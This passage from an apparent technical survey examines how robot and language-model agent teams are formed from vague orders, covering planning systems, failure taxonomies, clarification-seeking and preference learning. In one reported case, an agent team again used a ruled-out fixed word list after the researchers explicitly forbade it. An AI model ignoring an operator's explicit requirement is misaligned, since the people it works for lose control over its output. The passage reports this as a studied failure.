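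The first guess matters most, because every later step depends on it. If the official wanted to know whether ambulances can reach the hospital, even a perfect search of the roofs won't answer the question. The number of drones is a guess about an amount, and trait-based methods try to estimate such amounts from data. The finished assignments don't show which parts are guesses. "Send two drones" looks the same whether the model divided the area of the district by the area one drone can cover or just produced a plausible number.

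### SMART-LLM and its coalition stage

*SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) makes coalition formation a separate stage. It prompts a language model three times, with prompts that look like commented Python code. The first prompt lists the objects in the environment and the skills that robots can have, and the model splits the instruction into subtasks without considering which robot has which skill. The second prompt adds the actual robots, and the model briefly explains which of them suit each subtask. With the third prompt, the model turns that explanation into a program, which the robots then run.

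The matching rule uses sets of skills. If subtask k needs the skills T(k), a robot with the skills S can do it alone when T(k) ⊆ S. If no single robot qualifies, the subtask needs a team whose skills together cover the list:

T(k) ⊆ S(1) ∪ S(2) ∪ … ∪ S(Q).

The union of skills is the same for one drone as for ten, so the rule can't determine how many the district needs. SMART-LLM handles quantities through limits written into the prompt, such as the heaviest object a robot can lift, and through examples in which extra robots make up for such a limit. In a trial with real robots and the instruction "patrol the regions", it sent one or more robots to each region depending on the region's size and how far each robot could see. Kannan and colleagues say that the numbers were appropriate but give no success rate. The model also had the size of each region, which an official who says only "the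 flooded district" hasn't supplied.

The main test used 36 instructions in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household tasks. With GPT-4, SMART-LLM succeeded on 71 per cent of the hardest group, which contained eight tasks that no robot could do alone. A rule-based allocator given subtasks from the same decomposition stage succeeded on 14 per cent, and random assignment succeeded on none. The language model therefore helped to choose teams as well as to split up the instruction. But the results were unstable. Five repeat runs on randomly selected tasks from the hardest group averaged 48 per cent success, with a standard deviation of 40 points.

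Removing the coalition stage lowered overall success from 75 to 60 per cent. Success fell most on the simplest tasks, from 100 to 66 per cent, because all the allocation examples in the prompt showed robots teaming up, and the model then sent several robots to jobs that needed one. Expert demonstrations cause a similar problem, because a surplus in the examples becomes part of the requirement.

*MRBench* (2026), a benchmark for choosing the smallest sufficient team, notes that SMART-LLM's released prompt includes an instruction to use the fewest robots needed, but the 2023 paper does not measure whether the teams were minimal. When no robot had the necessary skills, SMART-LLM produced no allocation with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, but assigned unsuitable robots with GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

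### Successors that check the plan

Later systems pass the language model's output to software that can reject it. *LaMMA-P* (2024) combined a language model with a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a stated goal. It also introduced MAT-THOR, a benchmark of 70 household tasks, including 20 vague commands that deliberately omit crucial details. In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026), one language-model agent splits the instruction, a second layer divides the work among types of robot, and a third writes a formal planning problem for each robot. If the planner fails, its error message goes back to the agents, which revise their own prompts and try again, up to five times.

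| Method (all with GPT-4o) | Largely independent subtasks (%) | Six or more dependent subtasks (%) | Vague commands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-LLM | 70 | 20 | 6 |
| LaMMA-P | 93 | 77 | 45 |
| Kawabe and Takano | 95 | 84 | 60 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. Vague commands are still clearly the hardest category for every method, even though the benchmark's versions are easier than real ones in one respect. Each has a single correct end state, so a method succeeds by guessing what the benchmark's designers had in mind, whereas a real order to check a flooded district has several reasonable readings.

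The feedback loop is good at finding physical requirements that the instruction left out. In one example, the instruction was to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the light. The planner reported that the tomato could not go in because the fridge was shut, so the system added a step for another robot to open it. That robot then blocked the way, and the next revision added a step for it to move aside. A planner can find gaps like these because they make the plan impossible, but it can't detect that a workable plan is not what the operator wanted, for example if the tomato was meant to go on the counter.

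Kawabe and Takano's system also fails differently from SMART-LLM. On vague commands, it met 60 per cent of goal conditions and completed 60 per cent of tasks, which implies that its failed runs achieved almost nothing. SMART-LLM met 42 per cent of the conditions but completed only 6 per cent of the tasks, so its failed runs met more than a third of the conditions on average. An operator will notice a missing plan at once, but may mistake a partly finished search for a complete one.

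In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the mission twice, once as a plan and once as formal constraints on timing and order. An algorithm looks for contradictions between the two. Another program then tries to compute movements that satisfy both, and sends back a diagnosis if it can't. The researchers tested seven scenes, including an earthquake rescue with a crane, a robot dog, an ambulance, a drone and a bulldozer. With GPT-5, the system produced feasible movements in 91.4 per cent of 140 runs. The movements also did what the original instruction asked in 87.9 per cent of all runs, which leaves five runs where the plan passed every automatic check but was wrong.

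Dai and colleagues describe how this can happen. An operator asks for two trucks to drive to their destinations in parallel without coming within a metre of each other. In the first plan they meet at a crossing, and the program reports a collision. The language model may fix this by sending one truck after the other. The new plan is safe and feasible, so no error message appears, even though the trucks no longer move in parallel. Comparing the plan with the constraints doesn't reliably prevent this, because the same model wrote both and may have left "in parallel" out of both.

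Dai and colleagues also ran SMART-LLM with newer models on two household scenes. It succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with GPT-5, against 90 and 100 per cent for their own system. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, it succeeded in only 0 to 10 per cent. Those low figures are weak evidence of how well the models understood the instructions, because some replies contained extra text that stopped the program from running and most of the Qwen runs timed out.

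Some systems revise the team during the work, which helps when a guess turns out to be wrong. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) describes a system that replans when a robot reports a relevant event, such as a collapsed bridge in the flooded district, and can give part of a task to a person if the robots can't do it. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that forms subgroups of robots as the task proceeds. Each robot has its own language-model agent, and a manager in each subgroup leads the discussion about what to do next.

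### Composing a team of software agents

Robots come with fixed hardware, but a system can create a software agent for almost any role by writing a new prompt, so it has to decide which roles are worth having. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) gives a planning model the task description and a catalogue of agent profiles. The model proposes a team and has to justify each role by explaining what would be lost if that role were removed or merged with another. For a written report on the flooded district, it might propose one agent for satellite images and another for emergency calls, but it might not be able to justify a "flood expert" that only comments on their findings. The system then edits the chosen profiles to remove irrelevant duties, invented qualifications and unsupported numbers.

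AutoSwarm divides the work into task units. Each unit has a goal, a responsible agent, an expected result, conditions for accepting that result and a link to a larger objective. A supervising agent normally reviews the result. Work that depends on a unit can start only after that unit's result has met the conditions and passed any required review. The team stays the same throughout, but supervisors can add or change units.

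Li and colleagues ran AutoSwarm on 117 problems from Plancraft, a test of crafting items in a simulated Minecraft world. Every set-up in this table used the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and the same reasoning setting.

| Set-up | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 74.4 |
| AutoSwarm without written output requirements | 70.1 |
| Independent agents that exchange no messages | 70.1 |
| Teamwork, an earlier discussion-based method | 63.2 |
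| AutoSwarm without supervisors' reviews | 61.5 |
| One agent | 60.7 |
| Coordinator and three members, with one exchange between members | 52.1 |
| Coordinator and three members | 48.7 |
| Group discussion and a vote | 39.3 |

AutoSwarm solved 16 more problems than one agent, a substantial gain. It solved only five more than independent agents in a single run, which could be chance. It also beat single agents by 10 to 15 percentage points on 20 long programming tasks, depending on the model. On 80 investment-banking tasks, it fully satisfied the graders on 41.3 per cent, compared with a published 35.3 per cent for the same model alone.

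These experiments are better evidence that reviewing work helps than that choosing roles does. AutoSwarm solved 15 fewer Plancraft problems without the reviews, but no experiment replaced the chosen team with a generic one while keeping the rest of the system the same. The tasks were also fairly explicit, since Plancraft names the item to make and the programming tasks come with written requirements. The results therefore don't show how well AutoSwarm would interpret a request as vague as the official's.

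*TeamLLM* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) uses the same four roles for every task, taken from Belbin's theory of human teams: a coordinator, a "plant" who proposes ideas, a "monitor evaluator" who criticises them and an implementer who judges whether they are practical. All four contribute to every step. Human graders scored ten models on future scenarios that required identifying problems, choosing one and developing a plan. All ten models had higher average scores as a team than alone, by between 5 and 23 points out of 186, and the gain was statistically significant for seven. But the team writes at least five messages per step, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the roles from the effect of the extra work.

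Fixed roles suit tasks that need several views of the same material. An operator can't use them to decide whether a flood report needs someone who can read satellite images, because the four roles describe ways of discussing a problem rather than abilities a task requires.

### When a team is worth having

A language model that can propose a team can also propose one where a single agent would do. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a computation can run on several processors. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can speed it up by at most

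1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Five agents can finish a task at most about 3.6 times as fast as one agent when 90 per cent of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times when half can, and 1.2 times when only 20 per cent can. Agents can photograph different streets in parallel, but choosing an ambulance route from the photographs has to wait until they arrive.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested one to five agents on programming jobs with 20 subtasks each, using three models. As the formula predicts, teams gained most when the subtasks were independent. When the researchers assigned subtasks in advance, the median speed was 1.36 times that of one agent. When the agents divided the subtasks among themselves, it was 0.88 times, slower than working alone. The self-organised teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks, because agents overwrote one another's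 files or started on a function before the parts it needed existed. However, a slow agent held up the self-organised teams for less time.

A team can be much more expensive than one agent and only slightly faster. For jobs made up mostly of steps that depend on earlier ones, teams with assigned subtasks were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the price.

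The researchers specified which subtasks depended on which, so the teams never had to work this out. With a vague instruction, the language model has to guess the dependencies too. *IMR-LLM* (2026), a study of industrial robots, reports that an earlier language-model method often generated incomplete dependencies for complex multi-robot tasks. When a dependency is missing, the system treats more of the job as parallel than it should, so it uses too many agents and starts some too early.

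### Written requirements compared with measured traits

The language model's main advantage is that it can handle a new task immediately. SMART-LLM's prompts contained 12 worked examples, none of them from the test set, whereas Srikanthan and Ravichandar's clustering method needs demonstrations of each task. A language model can also draw on general knowledge that no trait matrix contains. For example, Kannan and colleagues use the instruction to close a laptop and watch television "in a dimly lit room", which implies switching off the lights but never mentions it.

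The disadvantage of using a language model is that the requirements it produces are not measurements. When a trait-based method infers that moving debris takes 45 kg of payload, the figure may be too high, but an engineer can trace it to particular missions and correct it. A language model's requirement of two drones may have no data behind it, and another run may produce three. A classical planner guarantees that the plan reaches the goal in the formal problem, but not that the language model wrote the right goal.

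The two approaches have complementary strengths. Fu and colleagues' method learns thresholds from test results, but someone must first list the traits a task depends on. A language model could plausibly supply that list, and tests could then determine how much of each trait the task needs. The main danger would be an omission, such as leaving out thermal imaging for a night search, because the tests can't add a missing trait.

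### How often the translation fails

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in teams of language-model agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Experts read the records of 150 runs and developed a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The researchers then used the taxonomy to label 1,642 runs. Problems of system design made up 44.2 per cent of the failures, problems between agents made up 32.3 per cent, and the rest were problems with checking the result.

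The group that makes up 44.2 per cent of failures also includes problems such as repeating finished steps, so the figure doesn't measure how often briefs are bad. Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.8 per cent of all failures, and going ahead without asking for clarification accounts for 6.8 per cent. In one case, researchers asked a team of agents for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and the resulting program chose from a small fixed list. A clearer instruction didn't fix this, as the team used a fixed list again after the researchers explicitly ruled one out.

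These figures probably understate the problem for vague instructions. A reviewer can label a run as disobeying the specification only if the specification says what to do. If the official never mentioned the hospital, a team that searches the roofs has not disobeyed the specification. Many of the tasks were also programming or mathematics problems with a stated goal, so agents had little reason to ask for clarification.

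The models in the study are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and there is little comparable data on newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to three models and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini-3-Flash. However, the percentages it prints for individual kinds of failure match those from 2025, so they can't show whether misread instructions now account for a smaller share of failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy, but it draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can describe how errors spread through a discussion but not how often teams misread the instruction.

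### When no agent holds the whole intent

A team can fail even when every agent completes its assignment, because some requirements apply only to the combined result. Suppose the official does explain that ambulances have to reach the hospital. A coordinator asks the boat to check the northern half of the route and a rover to check the southern half. The boat's agent reports that the north is passable, meaning by boat, and the rover's agent reports that the south is passable, meaning by road. Both reports are accurate, but together they wrongly suggest that an ambulance can get through. The original order required one vehicle to travel the whole way, but the coordinator didn't include that requirement in either assignment.

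The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme that sorts errors in such handoffs into four types: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. The word "passable" changed meaning between agents, which is referential drift. Leaving the ambulance out of the assignments is a data gap.

More layers of delegation create more chances to lose a condition. In Kawabe and Takano's system, three layers of agents rewrite the instruction before a robot acts on it. If each layer independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a condition, the condition would survive all three only 73 per cent of the time. Deadlines and limits on total cost are especially easy to lose because they apply to the whole mission and don't clearly belong to any one subtask.

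AutoSwarm addresses this by making a supervisor responsible for the larger objective. The supervisor combines the accepted results and checks them against the original requirements, so it might notice that the boat and the rover had used "passable" differently. In one of Li and colleagues' programming examples, a single agent left a required component as an empty stub, while AutoSwarm gave that component its own agent and tested the component before combining the parts. Splitting up a brief can therefore also protect a requirement, provided that an agent is made responsible for it.

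Another solution is to give every agent the full brief. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) does this for teams that write documents and code. Each agent receives the problem statement and its constraints, the part of the work it has to change, and a running summary of decisions and obstacles. The trained team passed 74.6 per cent of coding tests, compared with 61.3 per cent for a single model, although the experiments don't isolate the effect of sharing the brief. With the full order, the boat's agent would at least know that the route was for ambulances. But if the order said only "check the flooded district", no agent would learn about a hospital from it.

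## Asking the operator: questions, comparisons and corrections

If an operator orders a team to "check the flooded district", an agent could ask whether that includes the road to the hospital, and the operator could answer in one sentence. But each question takes the operator's time and may delay the team, so an agent that asks about everything is not much use. An operator who can't answer a question, such as how much sensing a search needs, may still be able to choose the better of two proposed teams or correct a bad one.

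### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a team heading to a collapsed building will need a debris robot with probability 0.3. Sending the robot incurs a loss of 20, and lacking it when the job needs it incurs a loss of 100. Leaving it behind has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so a team that doesn't ask should send it and accept the loss of 20. A team that asks an operator who knows the answer sends the robot only when the job needs it, which reduces the expected loss to 0.3 × 20 = 6. If asking adds a loss of 5, the total is 11. Asking is worthwhile as long as it adds no more than 20 − 6 = 14.

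With a probability p, a cost c of sending the robot and a larger loss L from lacking it, the highest price worth paying is

min(c, pL) − pc.

This value is greatest at p = c/L, where the team would otherwise find it hardest to decide. Here that is p = 0.2, where an answer is worth 16. At p = 0.5 the team is more uncertain about the debris, but an answer is worth only 10, because the robot should go unless the operator rules out debris. At p = 0.05 and p = 0.8 an answer is worth 4, so a question that costs 5 isn't worth asking.

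The calculation assumes that the operator knows the answer. If the operator is wrong one time in ten, the value of asking falls from 14 to 10.2, and an official who has never seen the site may have nothing to add. The team also has to weigh the delay and, as *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out, the trust that an agent loses by asking too often. If the team can't reach the operator, it can keep a robot in reserve instead.

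### Choosing the better of two allocations

An operator who can't name the right amount of each trait can compare two allocations, A and B, and pick one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each allocation a score R and sets the probability that the operator prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

The score is a weighted sum of the trait totals at each task. A program looks for the weights that make the operator's choices most probable. These weights come from stated preferences, unlike those that Mallampati and Ravichandar infer from demonstrations.

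Suppose four rovers are split between the search and the debris. Allocation A sends three to the search and one to the debris, and B sends two to each. Each rover at the search adds w_s to R for its sensing, and each rover at the debris adds w_p for its payload, so R(A) − R(B) = w_s − w_p. With w_s = 2 and w_p = 1, the operator picks A about 73 per cent of the time. An operator who keeps picking B probably puts more weight on payload than on sensing.

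A plain weighted sum has an awkward consequence. Whenever w_s is larger than w_p, the highest score comes from sending all four rovers to the search, which few operators would want. Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021), in *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, avoid this by letting rewards diminish. In their problem a fleet of robots visits regions of interest, and ψ visits to a region earn

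1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(ψ−1),

where γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.5 for both tasks in the rover example, sending all four to the search scores 3.75, while A and B both score 4.5.

The user sees two sets of tours for the whole fleet and picks one. If the user always picks the set with the higher reward, each choice gives a linear inequality that rules out some of the possible weights. Wilde and colleagues show only pairs for which both answers are still possible, since the answer to any other question would not rule out any weights. A second version handles users who sometimes choose inconsistently. They tested the approach in simulation with real monitoring sites. Of the studies here, this is the closest to coalition formation, because the operator judges the plan of a whole fleet. But the robots collect rewards from places and don't pool their traits to meet a requirement.

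If the debris weighs 40 kg, one rover alone achieves nothing, and adding a second finishes the job. A weighted sum has to credit both rovers equally, and diminishing rewards give the first more credit than the second. Comparisons can therefore reveal which trade-offs an operator would accept, but a score needs a threshold to represent a minimum requirement.

Well-chosen questions save the operator work. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) chooses questions by how much worse the resulting plan could be rather than by how uncertain the weights are, because different weights can produce the same plan. Likewise, in the debris robot example, an answer is useless if it can't change the allocation. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) also uses the expected value of the answer to decide when to ask, but assumes that people reply immediately. *Batch Active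 Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) prepares several comparisons together, which suits an operator who has ten minutes now but none later, or several operators who share the same preferences.

More answers do not help if the list of traits is incomplete. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave a robot one demonstration and then ten preferences. When an existing learning method lacked one of the three relevant features, its performance fell as the preferences came in, because it treated them as feedback about the two features it had. Similarly, if a coalition planner has no entry for thermal imaging and the operator keeps choosing drones for their thermal cameras, the planner will wrongly conclude that mobility is important.

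An operator can tell the planner more with a comment than with a choice between two options. A comment such as "more sensing, and never mind the payload" names the trait to change, while a choice between A and B only gives a direction. In the user studies of *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), which involved a single robot, learning from such comments led to ratings 23.9 per cent higher on average than learning from choices, and took 11.3 per cent less time.

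Apart from the work of Wilde and colleagues, this evidence comes from single robots. *O-MAPL* (2025) does use preferences to train several agents at once, an area it describes as underexplored. It learns how each agent should act from pairs of recorded team behaviour, but doesn't decide which agents should be on the team.

### Correcting a proposed team

An operator who rejects both allocations can change one of them, and the planner then has to infer why. If the operator swaps a rover for a drone, the coalition loses 2 units of sensing and 20 kg of payload and gains 2 units of mobility. The operator may have wanted only the mobility, but a program that adjusts every weight will also lower the weights on sensing and payload.

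*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) tested a robot arm that changed only one weight in its objective each time a person corrected it by pushing it. With this limit, people less often taught the robot the opposite of what they intended. Changing one weight at a time improved learning and performance when every part of the objective was wrong, but did not improve performance when only one part was.

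Shi and Sukhatme (2024), in *Inverse Risk-sensitive Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, study corrections to an allocation directly. Each robot captures one target and may suffer damage in the process. The planner maximises the total reward while keeping the probability that all robots stay intact above a threshold δ. It also allows for people who perceive a probability p as

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

with α and β describing the supervisor's attitude to risk. When the supervisor suggests a different allocation, the method looks for the smallest change to α, β and δ that would have made the planner produce it. Shi and Sukhatme want a small change because the existing settings embody expertise and past data that a single suggestion shouldn't erase.

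Suppose two robots each have a 90 per cent chance of staying intact, and δ is 85 per cent. The chance that both stay intact is 81 per cent, so the planner sends only one. If the supervisor sends both instead, the planner can lower δ to 81 per cent, which lets robots take more risk of any kind. Alternatively, it can raise α, which discounts small risks but makes a very dangerous job look worse. Either change explains the correction, but they lead to different allocations later. The choice between them depends on how the designer weighs a change in δ against a change in α.

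The method treats every correction as being about risk. If a supervisor swaps two robots because the target needs a longer arm, the method will either change the risk settings or find no solution. Shi and Sukhatme tested their algorithm in simulation, where it needed much less time and memory than a brute-force search. Each target took only one robot, so no coalitions formed.

*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization* (2024) applies the idea to robots that collect data and can handle several, possibly conflicting, suggestions at once. It leaves open what to do when a person's preferences affect both the objective and the constraints. This is common with coalitions, since an operator may value speed more and also insist on a higher minimum of sensing.

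Corrections can also change how a fixed team behaves. Huang, Luo and Liu (2021), in *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments*, simulated five drones searching an earthquake site. A user could ask for more or less speed, height, spacing or distance from obstacles. The researchers sorted the preferences of about 20 volunteers into aggressive, medium and reserved, then generated about 20,000 artificial users from these types. A system trained on these artificial users needed two updates to predict 30 new preference samples with an error below 0.05, while the error of a version without this training stayed above 0.05. The training works because new users resemble the ones it covered, so someone unlike them, who wants to fly fast but far from obstacles, might need to make many more corrections.

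Operators often correct a proposed team in steps, for example by removing a rover and then adding two drones. They don't want the intermediate team, so a planner that learns from each step separately may learn the wrong preferences. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that learns from the whole sequence instead. In one of the paper's two user studies, participants corrected a simulated team of robots moving in formation around a danger zone.

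### Letting the planner decide when to ask

Comparisons and corrections require someone to pay attention to the plan. Otherwise the planner has to detect its own uncertainty, and a language model's confidence is a poor guide because it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep open.

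The KnowNo system has a language model list possible next steps and give each a probability. Before deployment, the designers run the model on N example instructions with known correct steps. For each example, they record 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct step, then sort these scores from lowest to highest. If the robot may fail in a fraction ε of cases, the cut-off q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. On a new instruction, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. It acts if one option remains and asks the operator to choose if there are more.

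With 19 examples and a target of 90 per cent, the cut-off is the 18th score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. For "check the flooded district", the model might give 0.55 to searching the roofs, 0.35 to checking the hospital road and 0.10 to inspecting the flood wall, so the robot asks about the first two. With a less accurate model, the cut-off is higher and the robot asks more often, but it still meets the target. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

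If a team made 15 decisions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all of them would be right only 21 per cent of the time. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, therefore calibrate on complete missions. The robots in their system, S-ATLAS, choose actions in turn, and each sees what the others have chosen. Each example mission's score is based on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct decision, across all robots and steps. A cut-off based on these scores then applies to every decision.

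The guarantee is that the team's whole plan will be correct in at least the chosen share of missions. It holds under several conditions:

- new missions come from the same distribution as the example missions;
- the operator always answers correctly;
- the robots carry out every action without error.

The guarantee is also an average over missions. If four missions in five are household chores and the rest are rescues, a planner that gets 99 per cent of the chores and 54 per cent of the rescues right meets a target of 90 per cent. Strictly, the average also runs over sets of examples, so every new mission needs a fresh set. Ren and colleagues avoid this by using 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, so that the guarantee holds for one fixed set with 99 per cent confidence.

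A plan is "correct" if it agrees with what the designers marked as right. If they had always taken "check the district" to mean searching the roofs, the guarantee would cover finding the roofs but not the hospital.

Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 household missions with 1 to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90 per cent, 94.6 per cent of plans were correct and the robots asked for help with 4.4 per cent of decisions. Raising the target to 95 per cent raised these figures to 96.6 and 8.1 per cent. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker model, the robots asked for help with 25 per cent of decisions at the lower target and 40 per cent at the higher one. Even at a rate of 4.4 per cent, a team of 15 robots that each make ten decisions would ask about seven times.

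The alternative is to treat the team as a single robot that chooses a combination of actions. With 28 actions per robot, two robots have 784 combinations and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. In a test with two robots, Llama 2-7b and a target of 90 per cent, the robots asked for help 88 per cent of the time with this approach and 29 per cent with S-ATLAS. The real gap is probably smaller, because S-ATLAS makes two decisions at each step and the alternative makes one. If both rates are per decision, the robots ask 0.58 questions per step with S-ATLAS and 0.88 with the alternative.

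### What language-model agents do when a task is unclear

Most agents decide for themselves whether to ask, without a calibrated rule. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how they decide, using 48 computer tasks such as setting directory permissions. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models (two from DeepSeek, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and tools. It ran each combination of task version, model and harness three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

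| Version of the task | Finished (%) | Kept to the constraints (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Unclear constraints are the most worrying case because the work gets done and looks fine. The zero in the last row is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules they broke, but an operator who forgot to mention that two of the drones belong to the airport would still be unhappy that the agents used them.

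Agents seldom asked questions, doing so in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6 per cent in the fourth, NullClaw, averaged over the six unclear versions. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results on the complete task. Success rose by 24.1 points to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, and by 6.6 points to 31.6 per cent when it was ambiguous. Agents apparently notice a missing goal more easily than an ambiguous one. The gain was only about 3 points for unclear constraints, because agents rarely asked about them.

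In LHAW, Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 variants, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On 100 variants of tool-use tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 47 per cent when it could not ask questions and 78 per cent when it could, compared with 100 per cent of the full tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 per cent of attempts at these variants, and its success rate rose from 42 to 74 per cent. On software repairs, it asked in 81 per cent of attempts and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and stayed at 79 per cent.

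The prompt also affected how much an agent asked. Over 300 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when the prompt described the user as a very busy executive, 186 when it said nothing about the user, and 266 when it described a supervisor waiting to help. The answers raised the agent's average progress through the tasks by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points, respectively. The 80 questions added between the second and third prompts therefore helped about a quarter as much, on average, as the 62 added between the first and second, so the agent seems to have left out its less useful questions first when it asked fewer. Pu and colleagues did not estimate the value of the user's time, which an operator would need to know to decide when the agent should have stopped asking.

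An agent can be unsure because the task is difficult or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) prompts agents to report the two separately. At each step, the agent rates its confidence in its next action and separately rates, from 0 to 1, how much the request leaves open. It must ask for clarification when the second rating is at least 0.5. Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, on 100 online shopping tasks and 100 household tasks, half of them deliberately vague.

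Matsnev scores the agents by F1, which combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked. With two confidence ratings instead of one, the average F1 on household tasks was 73 per cent higher, at 0.68. On shopping tasks it was 0.46. An agent that always asked would score 0.67, because half of the tasks are vague, so accuracy is more informative. Averaged over the models, the agents judged correctly whether to ask in about 68 per cent of household tasks but only 49 per cent of shopping tasks, which is no better than chance. The extra ratings may also distract the agents from the task, since average task success across all of Matsnev's benchmarks was 28.6 per cent with one rating and 27.0 per cent with two.

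All three studies test agents that work alone. Cemri and colleagues counted how often teams of agents failed by going ahead without asking, but not how often a question would have helped.

### Who in a team should ask

If ten agents notice the same gap and each asks the operator about it at a cost of 5, one answer costs 50 in total. Agents deciding separately can also ask too little. If an answer would save each of four agents 2, none of them should ask on its own account, because 2 is less than the cost of asking, even though the answer is worth 8 to the team. The decision to ask therefore belongs with an agent that can add up what the answer is worth to everyone, usually the coordinator that divides up the order. The coordinator is also the only agent that sees a gap in the order as a whole, such as the missing hospital, before each agent receives its own part.

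Agents in the field notice other things, such as blocked streets. A rover that finds one should first ask whether a drone can see a way round, because a teammate can answer that and the official probably can't. If the answer depends on what the official wants, the rover should pass the question to the coordinator. The coordinator can check whether the question has already been asked, put it to the official only once, and send the answer to every agent it affects. Nobody appears to have compared this arrangement with letting every agent ask the official directly.

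In S-ATLAS, an uncertain robot turns to its teammates before the operator. It proposes a new order of turns, all the robots choose again, and the operator is told only if that fails. Wang and colleagues tried one reordering in each of five missions with three robots, and it removed the uncertainty in two. In one of these, a robot couldn't decide whether to go to a water bottle or to the fridge that contained it. When another robot chose first, the undecided robot had only the fridge left as an option. Reordering can clear up this kind of confusion, but it adds no information about what the operator wants. Repeating it until the robots are certain might also favour orders in which the model is merely overconfident.

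The robots in S-ATLAS see one another's decisions, including those the operator made for them, which should prevent some repeated questions. But the record contains only the chosen action. If the official sends the boat to the hospital road, the record shows the next robot where the boat went, but not that ambulances need to use the road. Recording the question and the reason along with the answer would help.

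The coordinator can interrupt the operator less often by sending questions in batches, but it has to send each batch before any agent takes a step that depends on an answer. It should also keep the questions in a batch separate. In LHAW, the most common fault was poor question quality, mainly because agents packed several questions into one, and a coordinator that merges questions from ten agents could easily do the same.

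## Allocating agents while the requirement is still uncertain

A team often has to set out before it knows what the task requires. The operator may be unreachable or may not know either, and the weight of a debris pile may become clear only when a rover tries to lift it. A planner can allow for this by sending more agents than the task will probably need, or by assigning other agents to work close enough that they can come and help.

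### Sending more than the task will probably need

Suppose the debris weighs 40 kg with probability 0.8 and 60 kg with probability 0.2, and each rover carries 20 kg. Two rovers can move the lighter load but fall 20 kg short on the heavier one, so their expected shortfall is 0.2 × 20 = 4 kg. The actual shortfall is never 4 kg, and the average understates how far short the rovers fall when they fail.

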